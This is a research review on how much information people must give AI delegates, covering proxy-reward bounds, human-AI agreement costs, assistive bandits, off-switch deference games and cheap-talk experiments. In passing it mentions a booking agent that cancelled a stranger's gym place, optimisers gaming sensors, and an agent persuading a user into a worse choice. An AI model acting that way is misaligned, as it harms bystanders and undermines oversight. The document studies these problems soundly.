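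If the delegate had no information about the goal, the outcomes in those places would average at most *b*, even if negative rewards counted as zero. Raising the average for one place from *b* to *t* takes at least d(*t*, *b*) bits. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so nothing the delegate learns about one place helps with the others, and the required bits add up over all 1/*a* places.

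For example, with a safety threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level of 0.001, the KL factor is 0.5 · log₂(500) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999), or 3.98 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The table shows how the bound changes with attainability. The word counts assume one bit per character and six characters per word, including the space.

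| Highest attainability of any outcome | Minimum information | Approx. length in English words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 bits | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 40 bits | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits (0.5 kB) | 700 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 million bits (0.5 MB) | 700,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4 billion bits (0.5 GB) | 700 million |

The other inputs matter much less. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly doubles the KL factor, to 8.5 bits. Lowering the uninformed level instead, from one in a thousand to one in a million, raises the factor to about 9 bits.

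For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures. Each outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, so specifying one might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of terabytes. However, pointing out *some* safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing one in full. If one outcome in a trillion has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the KL factor is still under 10 bits, even if each outcome would fill a hard disk. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. They might be that rare in a system where countless details can each ruin the result, but we can't infer that from the size of the record.

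### Rewards that generalise

The least realistic assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes. With the five words "no layover over six hours", the traveller judges thousands of itineraries at once. If rewards were independent, the traveller would need a separate opinion on each itinerary, and on each combination of itinerary, seat number and weather on landing. Adding such details increases the bound because it makes each outcome less attainable, even though the traveller doesn't care about the details.

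Marklund and colleagues respond with Theorem 2, which covers the case where outcomes fall into known groups, the principal values all outcomes within a group equally, and the values of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but *a* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this is unlikely to help much. If each action's result is certain and similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a group is no more attainable than any of its members, and *a* doesn't change.

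That last condition fails for flights. Suppose there are a million acceptable itineraries, and each is on sale with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is on sale is 63%, so the bound falls from four million bits to about six. The coding agent could be near either extreme, depending on whether safe outcomes tend to become impossible together or separately, which neither theorem determines.

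The pessimistic view still has some merit, because Theorem 2 requires the delegate to know the groups in advance. Real rules have exceptions, and a strong optimiser tends to find them. "Cheaper is better" holds for most pairs of ordinary flights, but the cheapest ticket has the nineteen-hour wait. "Fewer power cuts" is also a good guide, but it fails if someone adjusts the sensors that record the cuts.

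### Limited optimisation and later feedback

The bound also applies only to a delegate that fully maximises its proxy. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a weaker delegate that starts from the policies that looked best before anyone knew anything and is penalised for moving away from an even mixture of them. A parameter λ sets the proxy's weight relative to that penalty. However few bits the message may contain, there is some proxy and some value of λ for which the average result beats the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that the lists of policies and outcomes are finite and that the starting policies sometimes differ in their true value.

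The improvement may be very small. Suppose two starting policies looked equally good, but one is really worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the proxy reflects that difference correctly. With λ = 1, the delegate chooses the better one 55% of the time and averages 0.51 instead of 0.50. The theorem doesn't determine which λ a developer should use, and setting λ too high brings back the danger.

The proof also uses a convenient proxy, the true reward function scaled down and mixed with random noise. Its errors cancel out on average, unlike those caused by people's omissions. For example, travellers who write only "cheapest" all leave out layovers, which pushes the delegate towards longer ones each time.

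Developers already limit optimisation in related ways, by keeping a language model close to its original version during later training or by stopping training early. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually deploy models with fixed parameters, and that such models don't explicitly maximise any outcome score in use. It is an open question whether they behave as if they did, so the theorem may not apply directly to current agents.

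A principal can also avoid the bound by giving rules about actions, because Theorem 1 covers only messages that give the delegate a score for outcomes. The theorem therefore does not set a minimum for instruction in general. "Do nothing" is two words long, and in this model it can secure roughly the contemporary value. "Ask me before you pay" is nearly as short. However, the principal must know which actions to require or forbid, and much of the appeal of a very capable delegate is that it might find a cure for cancer that nobody knows how to look for.

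Marklund and colleagues also assume that the principal fixes the goal before the delegate learns about the world. They call this restriction "clearly not optimal" and list three ways around it: the principal can give feedback while watching the delegate act, the delegate can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the delegate can learn from the environment what the principal wants.

People can communicate far less if the agent first reports which options are available. A traveller would need a very long message to rank every itinerary that might ever be on sale, but only three bits to choose one of the eight available today. This works only if the traveller can judge the options and sees them in time. Bird, for example, objected to the cancelled gym place after the agent had lost the ability to restore it. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when continued feedback prevents catastrophe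 to future work.

### What the delegate already knows

Assuming independent, identically distributed rewards also leaves the delegate with almost no useful shared background, because every outcome has the same chance of being good before the message arrives. The delegate has no reason to expect a traveller to prefer a direct flight to a night on an airport floor, whereas any current language model would predict this preference.

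The same information theory shows how much this could matter. If *B* is the delegate's background knowledge, and the proxy depends on the goal only through *B* and the message, then

*k* ≥ d(*t*, *b*)/*a* − I(*G*; *B*).

The message only has to supply what the background doesn't. If the total is four million bits and background supplies 99.9% of it, the remaining 4,000 bits would take about 700 words. If background supplies 99.999%, seven words might be enough. So the necessary length of a prompt depends mainly on how much of their goal a person shares with everyone else. Nobody knows what percentage background supplies for open-ended tasks. The floor of 65% in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment helps little in estimating it, because each choice there had only two options.

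The model's background knowledge also took human effort, because people had to write the text it learned from. Critch and Krueger count recorded human history as a form of instruction, and on that view the principal's side has already supplied most of the communication. Half a megabyte is small next to the many terabytes of text available for training a large language model, although only part of that text reveals what people want.

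A more serious limit is that background knowledge shortens the message only if the delegate acts on it. The theorem concerns the goal the delegate pursues, which can leave out things the delegate knows, as may have happened when the gym agent cancelled a stranger's place. A test of whether a model can predict people's preferences would therefore overstate how much its background knowledge shortens the message, unless the test also checks what the model does.

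The model also excludes what a delegate could learn from the present state of the world. The engineers at the electricity company set the sensor limits where they are for a reason, and a thoughtful delegate would treat those limits as evidence about what the engineers want. In Theorem 1, the proxy can't depend on anything the delegate discovers about the world.

### The cost of two-way agreement

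Some of these restrictions disappear if the two sides can hold a conversation. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyses how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement. The results below come from the revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

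There are *N* parties, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives. Each objective is a function *f* that gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The parties start with different beliefs about the state and different private evidence. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They have reached agreement when, for every objective and every pair of parties *i* and *k*,

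Pr(|E*ᵢ*[*f*] − E*ₖ*[*f*]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

In words, any two parties' expected scores must differ by at most ε, except with a probability below δ. For example, *f* could be 1 if the cheapest ticket would suit the traveller and 0 otherwise. If the agent's expectation is 0.8 and the traveller's is 0.1, they haven't agreed at ε = 0.1 and must keep talking.

Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible method of communication needs at least a constant times

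*M* · *N*² · log(1/ε)

bits. Ten times as many objectives take ten times as many bits. Adding a third party to a pair multiplies the expression by 9/4. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles it.

For one person, one agent and one objective at ε = 0.01, the expression is about 27, before the unspecified constant. This is far below the half megabyte in the earlier example because the task is different. Nayebi's parties have to agree on a single expected score, and in the version for limited parties, each can already work out the score of any state but doesn't know which state they are in. Applying the result to the flight means treating the traveller's tastes as part of the state. Agreement is also symmetrical, so the agent could equally meet the criterion by talking the traveller into the long layover.

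Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should look for a small set of values on which people can agree. The bound supports this only if the list of values is extremely long, because the communication required grows in proportion to the list's length. The bound is also a worst case, since Nayebi constructs objectives and beliefs that are hard to agree on. Real objectives that overlap may require much less communication.

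Differences in background knowledge can cost more than precision. Nayebi considers methods in which each bit can shift the relative likelihood of two states by only a limited factor, and in which the parties first work their way to common starting beliefs. For these methods, the minimum in hard cases is proportional to

*M* · *N*² · (*D*ν + log(1/ε)),

where *D* is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the parties' starting beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, *D*ν is 100,000, while demanding agreement to within 0.01 adds only about 7. If the parties start with the same beliefs, the large term vanishes. Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, and once the parties share their starting beliefs, the number of further messages it needs doesn't depend on the number of states.

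All this applies to parties with unlimited computing power. Nayebi also considers parties with limited computing power, which can only evaluate individual states and draw samples from each other's beliefs. Their procedure can take time that grows exponentially with the number of states. In one example, a single pair with common starting beliefs and a very loose standard (ε = δ = 1/2) must imitate perfect reasoners closely enough that an observer would have trouble telling them apart. The number of evaluations and samples this requires is about 1 followed by 19 trillion zeros.

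That number is an upper bound on what the procedure needs. Limited parties might manage with less, and people obviously do agree on things. The proven minimum is lower. With the same family of sampling procedures, the parties sometimes need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send their first message, because their beliefs differ only about a rare state that they must find by chance. If the difference is one in a million, they need around a million samples. Nayebi recommends directing tests at the states where a mistake would be dangerous instead of sampling all states evenly.

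### Why both sides need the same code

A delegate may decode a message by a different rule from the one the principal used to write it. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how much damage this can do, in a chapter that builds on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019).

In the game, a person and a robot face several slot machines with unknown odds. In each round, the person suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees whether it paid out. The robot never sees the payouts and can learn about them only from the person's suggestions.

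Suppose the person follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. If the last machine paid out, they suggest it again, and if not, they suggest a different one. This is a poor way to gamble alone, because the person keeps leaving good machines after a single loss. But it works perfectly as a code, because the robot can compare each suggestion with the machine it has just played to learn whether that machine paid out, which is one bit per round. Hadfield-Menell proves that the pair can then do as well as the best possible player who sees the payouts directly. As Chan and colleagues point out, a person who plays better alone isn't always easier to assist.

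Hadfield-Menell also derives a minimum for this game. For the robot to pick a wrong machine with probability at most *e*, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − *e*) · log₂*K* − 1 bits about which of the *K* machines is best. For eight machines and a 5% error rate, that is 1.85 bits. If each of the eight machines is equally likely to be best, the rate-distortion formula gives a higher minimum of 2.57 bits.

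In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, mutual information predicted performance well when the robot knew the person's rule. Across 12 versions of the person's strategy, the pair lost less when the person's first five suggestions revealed more about the best machine (a correlation of −0.82). The pair using win-stay-lose-shift finished 3.5 payouts behind a player who always chose the best machine, while the best strategy without a robot finished 3.2 behind.

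Hadfield-Menell then took robots trained to assist one kind of person and had them assist another kind. The table gives the change in total payouts, compared with playing alone, for a person who used win-stay-lose-shift.

| What the robot assumed about the person | Change in payouts |
|---|---|
| Uses win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 |
| Usually picks the machine with the best record so far | +0.94 |
| Already knows the best machine and usually picks it | −1.97 |
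| Plays the optimal strategy for learning alone | −2.21 |

The person used the same rule in every row, and an informed reader could still have inferred from each suggestion whether the last machine paid out. One wrong assumption cut the gain to a quarter, and the other two left the person worse off than playing alone.

The worst case is when the robot decodes a person's choices using the opposite of the rule they are following. Win-shift-lose-stay conveys exactly the same information as win-stay-lose-shift, but if a person follows the first and the robot assumes the second, it mistakes every win for a loss and every loss for a win. With machines that pay out 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% of the time, the robot will conclude that the 10% machine is the best and keep playing it.

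The shorter code for a traveller with one favourite flight, which averaged 2.0 bits, has a similar weakness. Suppose the delegate has the wrong favourite in mind and so swaps the codes for two flights, one with a probability of 65% and one with 5%. The traveller then gets the right flight only 30% of the time. Numbering the flights on a list that both could see would have taken three bits per booking and always succeeded. Researchers have studied compression between parties with different expectations, for example in Haramaty and Sudan's *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012) and in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (2018).

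A robot can protect itself against a wrong decoding rule by relying on less of the message. Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that usually plays the machine the person has suggested most often and occasionally tries each of the machines. It eventually settles on the best machine with any person who most often suggests the one with the best record so far. But this may take arbitrarily long, because the robot ignores most of what each suggestion could convey.

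Another safeguard is to make the message useful in itself. In a variant of the game, the person and the robot take turns playing, so the person's choices earn payouts as well as convey information. Leaving a machine because it has just paid out then costs the person money, so both sides have a reason to expect win-stay-lose-shift rather than the reverse.

In a simulated kitchen, a person and a robot prepare ingredients together, and only the person knows the recipe. The person can signal that they want soup by starting with the tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If they want the sandwich, they wait, because bread and meat go into both dishes. When the person chose informative actions like these, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over robots with different assumptions about the person. The rate was about 70% when the person cooked as if alone, and about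 40% when they also made mistakes.

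## Setting what each side knows and the other does not

In the simulated kitchen, only the person had hidden information. In most real tasks, each side knows something the other doesn't. When an agent books a flight, for example, the traveller knows their own tastes and the agent has seen the timetable. The best message depends on what both sides know. "No long layovers" is unnecessary if every flight on sale is direct, and a traveller who could see the timetable would just name a flight. Experimenters therefore have to set what each side knows, and then vary it.

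### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a small game in which each side knows one fact that the other does not. A principal wants to delete some files and asks an AI delegate for help. The principal's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the principal knows which. The delegate obtains code for the job and inspects it, so only the delegate knows whether it is legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code runs, both sides receive the payoff shown in the table.

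| Principal's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system only fails to delete the files. The delegate can run the code at once, wait for the principal to approve or refuse, or drop the job. The payoff is 0 if the code doesn't run, so a plan's average payoff is the sum of the payoffs in the cells where the code runs, divided by four.

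If the delegate always waits, the principal must decide knowing only the version. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the principal refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = +2, so the principal approves. The code runs in the two bottom cells, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the delegate runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, while the principal still approves on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. Legacy code then runs on both versions and modern code only on version 2.0, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No plan without messages does better. The principal has only four rules to choose from, and the delegate's best reply yields 1/2 if the principal always approves or always refuses, 3/4 if they approve only on version 1.0, and 7/4 if they approve only on version 2.0.

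If the principal sends one bit, "1.0" or "2.0", the delegate knows both facts and runs the code only when they match. The average payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible, because the pair collects every gain and avoids every loss.

The bit is therefore worth 2 − 7/4, or a quarter of a point. An experimenter who used the always-wait plan as the baseline would value the bit at a full point, four times its actual value. The other three quarters of a point come from a better division of labour, which the two sides could have agreed on without communicating about this particular job.

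The delegate could instead send the bit, telling the principal whether the code is legacy or modern, and let the principal decide. This plan also yields 2, but unlike the first, it requires the delegate to be able to wait for the principal's decision.

### When one side can decide alone

Garber and colleagues generalize this result. They call one side's observation *redundant* if it adds no information about the situation beyond what the other side's observation provides. Some optimal plan has the delegate always wait if the delegate's observation is redundant, and never wait if the principal's is. The better-informed side only has to know what the other side knows, not everything about the situation. A channel wide enough to carry one side's whole observation has the same effect, because it makes that observation redundant.

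The result extends the original Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and others in which the human knows everything relevant and an AI unsure of the human's preferences always has reason to accept being switched off. Garber and colleagues studied what happens when the AI has private information too. In the File Deletion Game, the AI no longer always has that reason, because the best plan without messages has it run legacy code without permission.

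Between the two extremes, extra knowledge can make the delegate more or less likely to wait for approval. One variant of the game has three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. Type A code has payoffs of 1, −2 and 3 on them, and type B code has payoffs of −5, 3 and 3. If the principal can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the delegate always to wait and the principal to approve only on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the principal sees the whole number, the best plan is for the delegate to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which the principal refuses on 1.0. This raises the average to 8/6, compared with 7/6 if the delegate always waited.

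In one of the paper's examples, a better-informed principal gets fewer questions. In another, a bug-fixing delegate asks questions more often after an upgrade that lets it count the bugs more precisely. How often a delegate checks in is therefore a poor measure of how well the two sides communicate.

### More messages, less deference

Giving the two sides more possible messages never lowers the best payoff they can reach together, because they can ignore the added messages and follow any plan that uses the smaller set. This applies only to the best plan, which a real pair may not find. Garber and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some plan reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

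Letting a delegate explain what it has seen can lead it to leave fewer decisions to the principal, not more, if the channel is too narrow. Garber and colleagues' example of this is abstract, so suppose that the delegate has a software update to install. The update is usually routine, but it has a 1% chance of being a rare kind, X, and a 1% chance of being another, Y. Only the delegate knows which kind it is. The principal has one of four equally likely machines, and only the principal knows which.

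The table shows each payoff multiplied by the probability of its update, so the average payoff is again the sum of the cells where the installation goes ahead, divided by four. The actual payoffs of the rare updates are a hundred times the numbers shown.

| Machine | Rare update X | Rare update Y | Routine update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
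| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The table changes one cell of Garber and colleagues' original from 1 to 1.5. With 1, the plan they call optimal only ties with one in which the delegate always waits. The change breaks the tie without affecting the argument.

*No signals from the delegate.* If the delegate always waits, the principal doesn't know which update is on offer. The rows for machines 1, 2 and 3 each add up to less than zero, so the principal approves only on machine 4, which yields 30/4 = 7.5. If the delegate installs routine updates unasked, those contribute −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5, and the principal's approvals on machine 4 add 20 from the rare ones. The result is 29.5/4, or about 7.4, which is slightly worse than always waiting.

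With two signals, the delegate can attach one of two words to its request. The best use of these words is to name the rare updates, X and Y. The principal accepts X on machines 1 and 4, which adds 15, and Y on machines 2 and 4, which adds another 15. No word is left for the routine update, so the delegate installs it without asking, which adds 9.5. The total is 39.5, and dividing by 4 gives an average of about 9.9.

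If the delegate also waited with the routine update, that update would have to share a word with a rare one, say Y. When the principal heard that word, it would approve on machine 2 (5 − 1 = 4) and machine 4 (10 + 10 = 20) and refuse on the others. With the 15 from X, that comes to 39/4, or 9.75, which is a little worse. Sharing one word between X and Y is worse still, because the principal could then approve rare updates only on machine 4.

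With three signals, every update gets its own word, and the delegate can always wait. The principal now also refuses routine updates on machines 1 and 2, so those machines contribute 11.5, and the total is 41.5/4, or about 10.4.

The payoff rises from 7.5 with no signals to 9.9 with two and 10.4 with three. The delegate waits in 100% of cases with no signals, 2% with two, and 100% with three.

The principal's messages can also change how often the agent defers. In another example, under the best plan, the agent asks for approval in 20% of cases when the principal can't send anything and in 40% when the principal can send a single bit, while the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.3. The bit rules out enough bad outcomes that some actions become worth asking about. An instruction may therefore be better even though it leads the agent to ask more questions.

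Garber and colleagues argue that even if these plans maximise the principal's payoff, it matters whether the delegate waits, because the payoff table may leave out part of what the principal wants. Bird's request to move up the waitlist, for example, left out the other members. Permission to act unasked is most dangerous when the stated goal has a gap like this.

### What the results assume

Four assumptions matter most: both sides share the same payoffs, they play a single round, the principal's feedback is free, and the principal is rational. Both sides also know the structure of the game and each other's plans.

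A principal who ignores what the delegate's behaviour reveals is not fully rational, and extra knowledge can then make the outcome worse. Garber and colleagues give an example with three situations, which the principal observes, and two kinds of code, which the delegate observes. Both kinds yield +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2, the good code yields +2 and the bad code −3. A principal who can't tell situations 1 and 2 apart approves in both, and the delegate drops the job whenever it has the bad code, so the average is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. A principal who recognises situation 2 calculates an average of −1/2 for it and always refuses there, overlooking that the delegate would have asked only with the good code. This lowers the overall average to 2/6.

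People can also give too much weight to evidence they share with an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although the two partly rest on the same facts. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the person decides better without the advice.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, penalizes asking for feedback. A warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. There is a 30% chance that the bracket is about to give way. For this operator, the fast grab is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot doesn't know how the operator weighs safety against speed, and asking carries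 a penalty of 100.

The operator's own estimate is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so an operator who relies on it will approve the grab. A robot that expects this won't ask, because asking would lose 100 without changing the decision, and the stack falls when the bracket is bad. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad, the operator can infer the danger from the question and stops the grab. The robot sees only a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop, but asking under this agreement still gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average over never asking.

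Over several rounds, the operator can learn without any agreement, by watching stacks fall. Tong also considers an operator who takes a question into account only from the next round. One question is then enough to change the operator's mind about the bracket, but too late for the current grab. An experimenter testing human principals therefore needs to decide whether to tell them what a question from the delegate means. If the experimenter doesn't, part of any loss may come from principals mistaking a warning for a formality.

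### When the delegate wants something else

When the two sides don't share payoffs, a wider channel may carry no more information. Economists study this with *cheap talk*, messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model, in which a better-informed sender talks to a receiver, whose action then affects both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

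For example, suppose a contractor knows the right size for a job, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The principal wants that size, but the contractor wants it 0.1 larger, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. Exact figures can't stay credible, because if the principal believed them, the contractor would add 0.1 to each one. The contractor can still credibly report whether the job is "small" (below 0.3) or "large" (above 0.3). The principal then chooses the middle of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. A contractor whose job is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two responses, so a contractor with a smaller or larger job gains nothing by lying.

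With this degree of conflict, no finer division is stable, so the contractor's message conveys at most 0.88 bits on average, however long it is allowed to be. Giving the principal private information doesn't necessarily help, since *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that it can make the sender's message less informative.

The principal can also stop asking and let the delegate decide, perhaps from a shortened list of options. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, compared the two approaches in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, with 230 participants in a first wave in 2014 and 236 in a later one. Half were managers (principals) and half were workers (delegates). In each round, a pair had to pick one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four states applied. The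 first number in each cell is the manager's payoff in points, and the second is the worker's.

| State | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 80 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 100, 100 |
| 4 (conflict) | 120, 10 | 80, 80 | 10, 120 |

The worker and the manager agreed on the best project in states 1 to 3, which were equally likely, and wanted opposite things in state 4. The experimenters set the chance of agreement at 75%, 60% or 40%. Participants played 20 rounds in which the worker sent a message from a fixed menu and the manager chose the project, and 20 in which the worker chose from the projects the manager allowed. In the last 20 rounds, the manager first picked which of these two arrangements to use.

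With these payoffs, a manager facing a selfish worker should delegate less as the chance of agreement falls. At 75%, full delegation earns the manager 72.5 points on average, against 50 for always picking A. At 60%, the best form of delegation is to forbid project C, which earns 70 points, against 64 for always picking A. At 40%, the manager should always pick A, which earns 82.7. A fully informed manager would earn between 100 and 109 points at all three levels, so the best rule captures 45% of the possible gain from the worker's knowledge at 75%, 15% at 60% and none at 40%.

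The first five rows of the table show what people did in the last ten rounds of each arrangement, and the final row shows what they did in the first ten rounds in which managers had a choice. Informativeness measures how closely messages tracked the true state, and influence measures how closely managers' choices tracked the messages. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Chance that interests agree | 75% | 60% | 40% |
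|---|---|---|---|
| Managers allowed all three projects | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Average number of projects allowed | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Informativeness of messages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Influence of messages | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Workers open about a conflict | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| Managers chose to delegate | 37% | 35% | 29% |

Workers nearly always told the truth in the first three states and nearly always hid the fourth. As the theory predicts, managers allowed fewer projects as conflict became more likely. However, their preference for keeping the decision themselves barely changed, and the trend in the last row is not statistically significant. When the experimenters removed the option of forbidding projects, managers delegated even less often, in 15% of cases at the middle level and 6% at the lowest.

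Informative messages did not always raise managers' earnings. Communication earned managers significantly more than delegation only at the 60% level. At 40%, managers earned less under both arrangements than they would have by ignoring the worker and always picking A. A larger communication budget would not have helped, because two bits are enough to name one of four states and most of the menus already let workers name the best project or the exact state.

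The form of the message did affect how open workers were about a conflict. At the 60% level, they were open in 15.7% of cases when the menu offered only statements of fact, but in 2.5% when it offered only recommendations. At 40%, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof also ran a separate lying game, in which 34% of workers always told the truth. How much a worker lied in that game was barely correlated with their honesty towards managers (0.10).

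The 75% condition ran only in the first wave and the 40% condition only in the second, with different menus, which weakens the comparison across all three levels. The menus are unlikely to explain the differences in informativeness, though, because those differences also appear within each wave. A bigger limit for studying instruction is that everyone knew the manager's payoffs. The experiment varied hidden facts and motives but not hidden preferences, so it can't show how well managers would have explained what they wanted.

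### The treatments to run

A basic design varies whether the principal knows their fact and whether the delegate knows theirs, then varies the budget within each of the four combinations. The File Deletion Game shows how much the results can depend on the combination. The table gives the best average payoff in each case. "Neither" means that the principal hasn't checked the version and the delegate hasn't inspected the code.

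| Who knows their fact | No message, delegate decides alone | No message, delegate may wait | One-bit message from the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delegate only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Principal only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |

If the delegate has to decide alone, the one-bit message is worth nothing in the top two rows, 0.5 when only the principal is informed, and 1.5 when both are. Inspecting the code doesn't help a delegate that never hears about the version, but it triples the value of hearing about it. If the delegate may wait for approval, the message adds only 0.25 in the bottom row and nothing elsewhere. An experimenter who ran only one cell of this table could correctly report the message's value as 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the cell.

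In the flight example, the experimenter can control what the principal knows by handing out a card of preferences, such as "a layover of more than six hours costs you $200". Principals in the uninformed condition get no card and learn their losses only at the end. The experimenter controls what the delegate knows by showing or hiding the layover times. These two choices give four groups, each of which books flights under several word limits, including zero. The experimenter pays both sides by the same rule so that a poor result doesn't come from conflicting motives.

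The experimenter has to run the zero-word condition with the actual delegate, because a floor worked out by reasoning alone can be wrong. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) split the clues to a logic puzzle between two AI agents that had to sort objects into bins. Neither agent could work out the full solution from its own clues. They trained separate versions of the agents that could volunteer clues, ask for them, do both or do neither. Some of the silent versions still solved more than 81% of the puzzles, because they had memorised likely sequences of moves in training. Llama 3.1 without written reasoning solved only 53% when it could both volunteer clues and ask for them, even with a program that filtered out invalid moves.

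The silent agents also tried more placements that the game rejected. Thirty people who played with the agents needed about as many steps with a silent partner as with a talkative one, but found the silent one more confusing. Peng and colleagues conclude that task success alone doesn't capture the quality of a collaboration. An experimenter can also record wrong attempts and confusion with little extra effort.

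If there are enough participants, it is also worth varying whether each side knows what the other can see and whether their information overlaps. A principal who knows that the delegate has the layover times can write "under six hours", while one who doesn't may use half the message budget asking for them. If the principal gets the timetable as well as the card, the delegate's knowledge becomes redundant and the principal only needs to name a flight. Messages that stay long in this condition suggest that principals are writing out of habit, without considering what the delegate needs.

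## Testing with human delegates first

When an AI agent books the wrong flight, we can't tell from the booking alone whether the traveller wrote too little or the agent misread the message. Giving the same message to a person helps to distinguish these cases. If a human delegate books the right flight from a twenty-word message, those words were enough for a cooperative reader with ordinary knowledge of air travel, and an agent that fails on the same message lacks something the human had. If the human fails too, the problem is more likely to be the message.

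A human baseline is not a ceiling. People skim, forget and get bored, and an AI delegate may do better on the same message.

### A principal with ten minutes a day

*The Absentee Billionaire*, a thought experiment by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, imagines an extreme shortage of communication. A man called Hugh wakes for ten minutes a day, spends $10 million and goes back to sleep. He has some goal, such as preserving the rainforest or building the world's tallest building, and the reader has to design a system that lets him achieve it. The designer can give Hugh a manual and a few hours of explanation, but no help after that. In a year, Hugh is awake for about 61 hours and spends $3.65 billion.

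Christiano judges a system by whether it serves Hugh nearly as well as *perfect delegation* would. Under perfect delegation, Hugh could pay people to adopt his goals completely, for no more money or effort than hiring them for similar work. These people would have no conflicting motives, but they would still have to find out what Hugh wants, and he has little time to tell them. Christiano thinks humanity could end up in a similar position once automated systems make decisions much faster and more often than people can oversee.

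The essay proposes no experiment, but researchers can reproduce parts of Hugh's situation in a laboratory. A cap on the message represents the ten minutes, and paying delegates according to the principal's result gives them a reason to adopt the principal's goal.

### Naming figures in fewer and fewer words

Psychologists have studied cooperative human pairs for decades with *repeated reference games*. A director (the principal) knows which of several odd-looking pictures is the target and describes it, and a matcher (the delegate) tries to pick it out. Each picture comes up several times. In Krauss and Weinheimer's 1960s work, a speaker who first compared a figure to an upside-down martini glass on a wire stand could later call it just "martini".

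Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran the classic version in 1986 with eight pairs of people and a set of tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes that have no agreed names. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman repeated it online in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) and analysed 83 pairs. Each pair went through the same twelve tangrams six times and could type as much as they liked. After every choice, both players saw whether it was right.

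Directors used far fewer words per figure by the end, and the share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first round to 4% in the last. About half of the matchers' messages contained a question mark. Over the whole experiment, the pairs typed about 46,000 words, or roughly eight per figure.

Picking one of twelve equally likely figures takes log₂12, or about 3.6 bits, whether the pair has just met or has finished five rounds, so the goal didn't get any simpler. Directors needed fewer words because the pair had built up a shared code, and the first descriptions were long mostly because the pair didn't have one yet.

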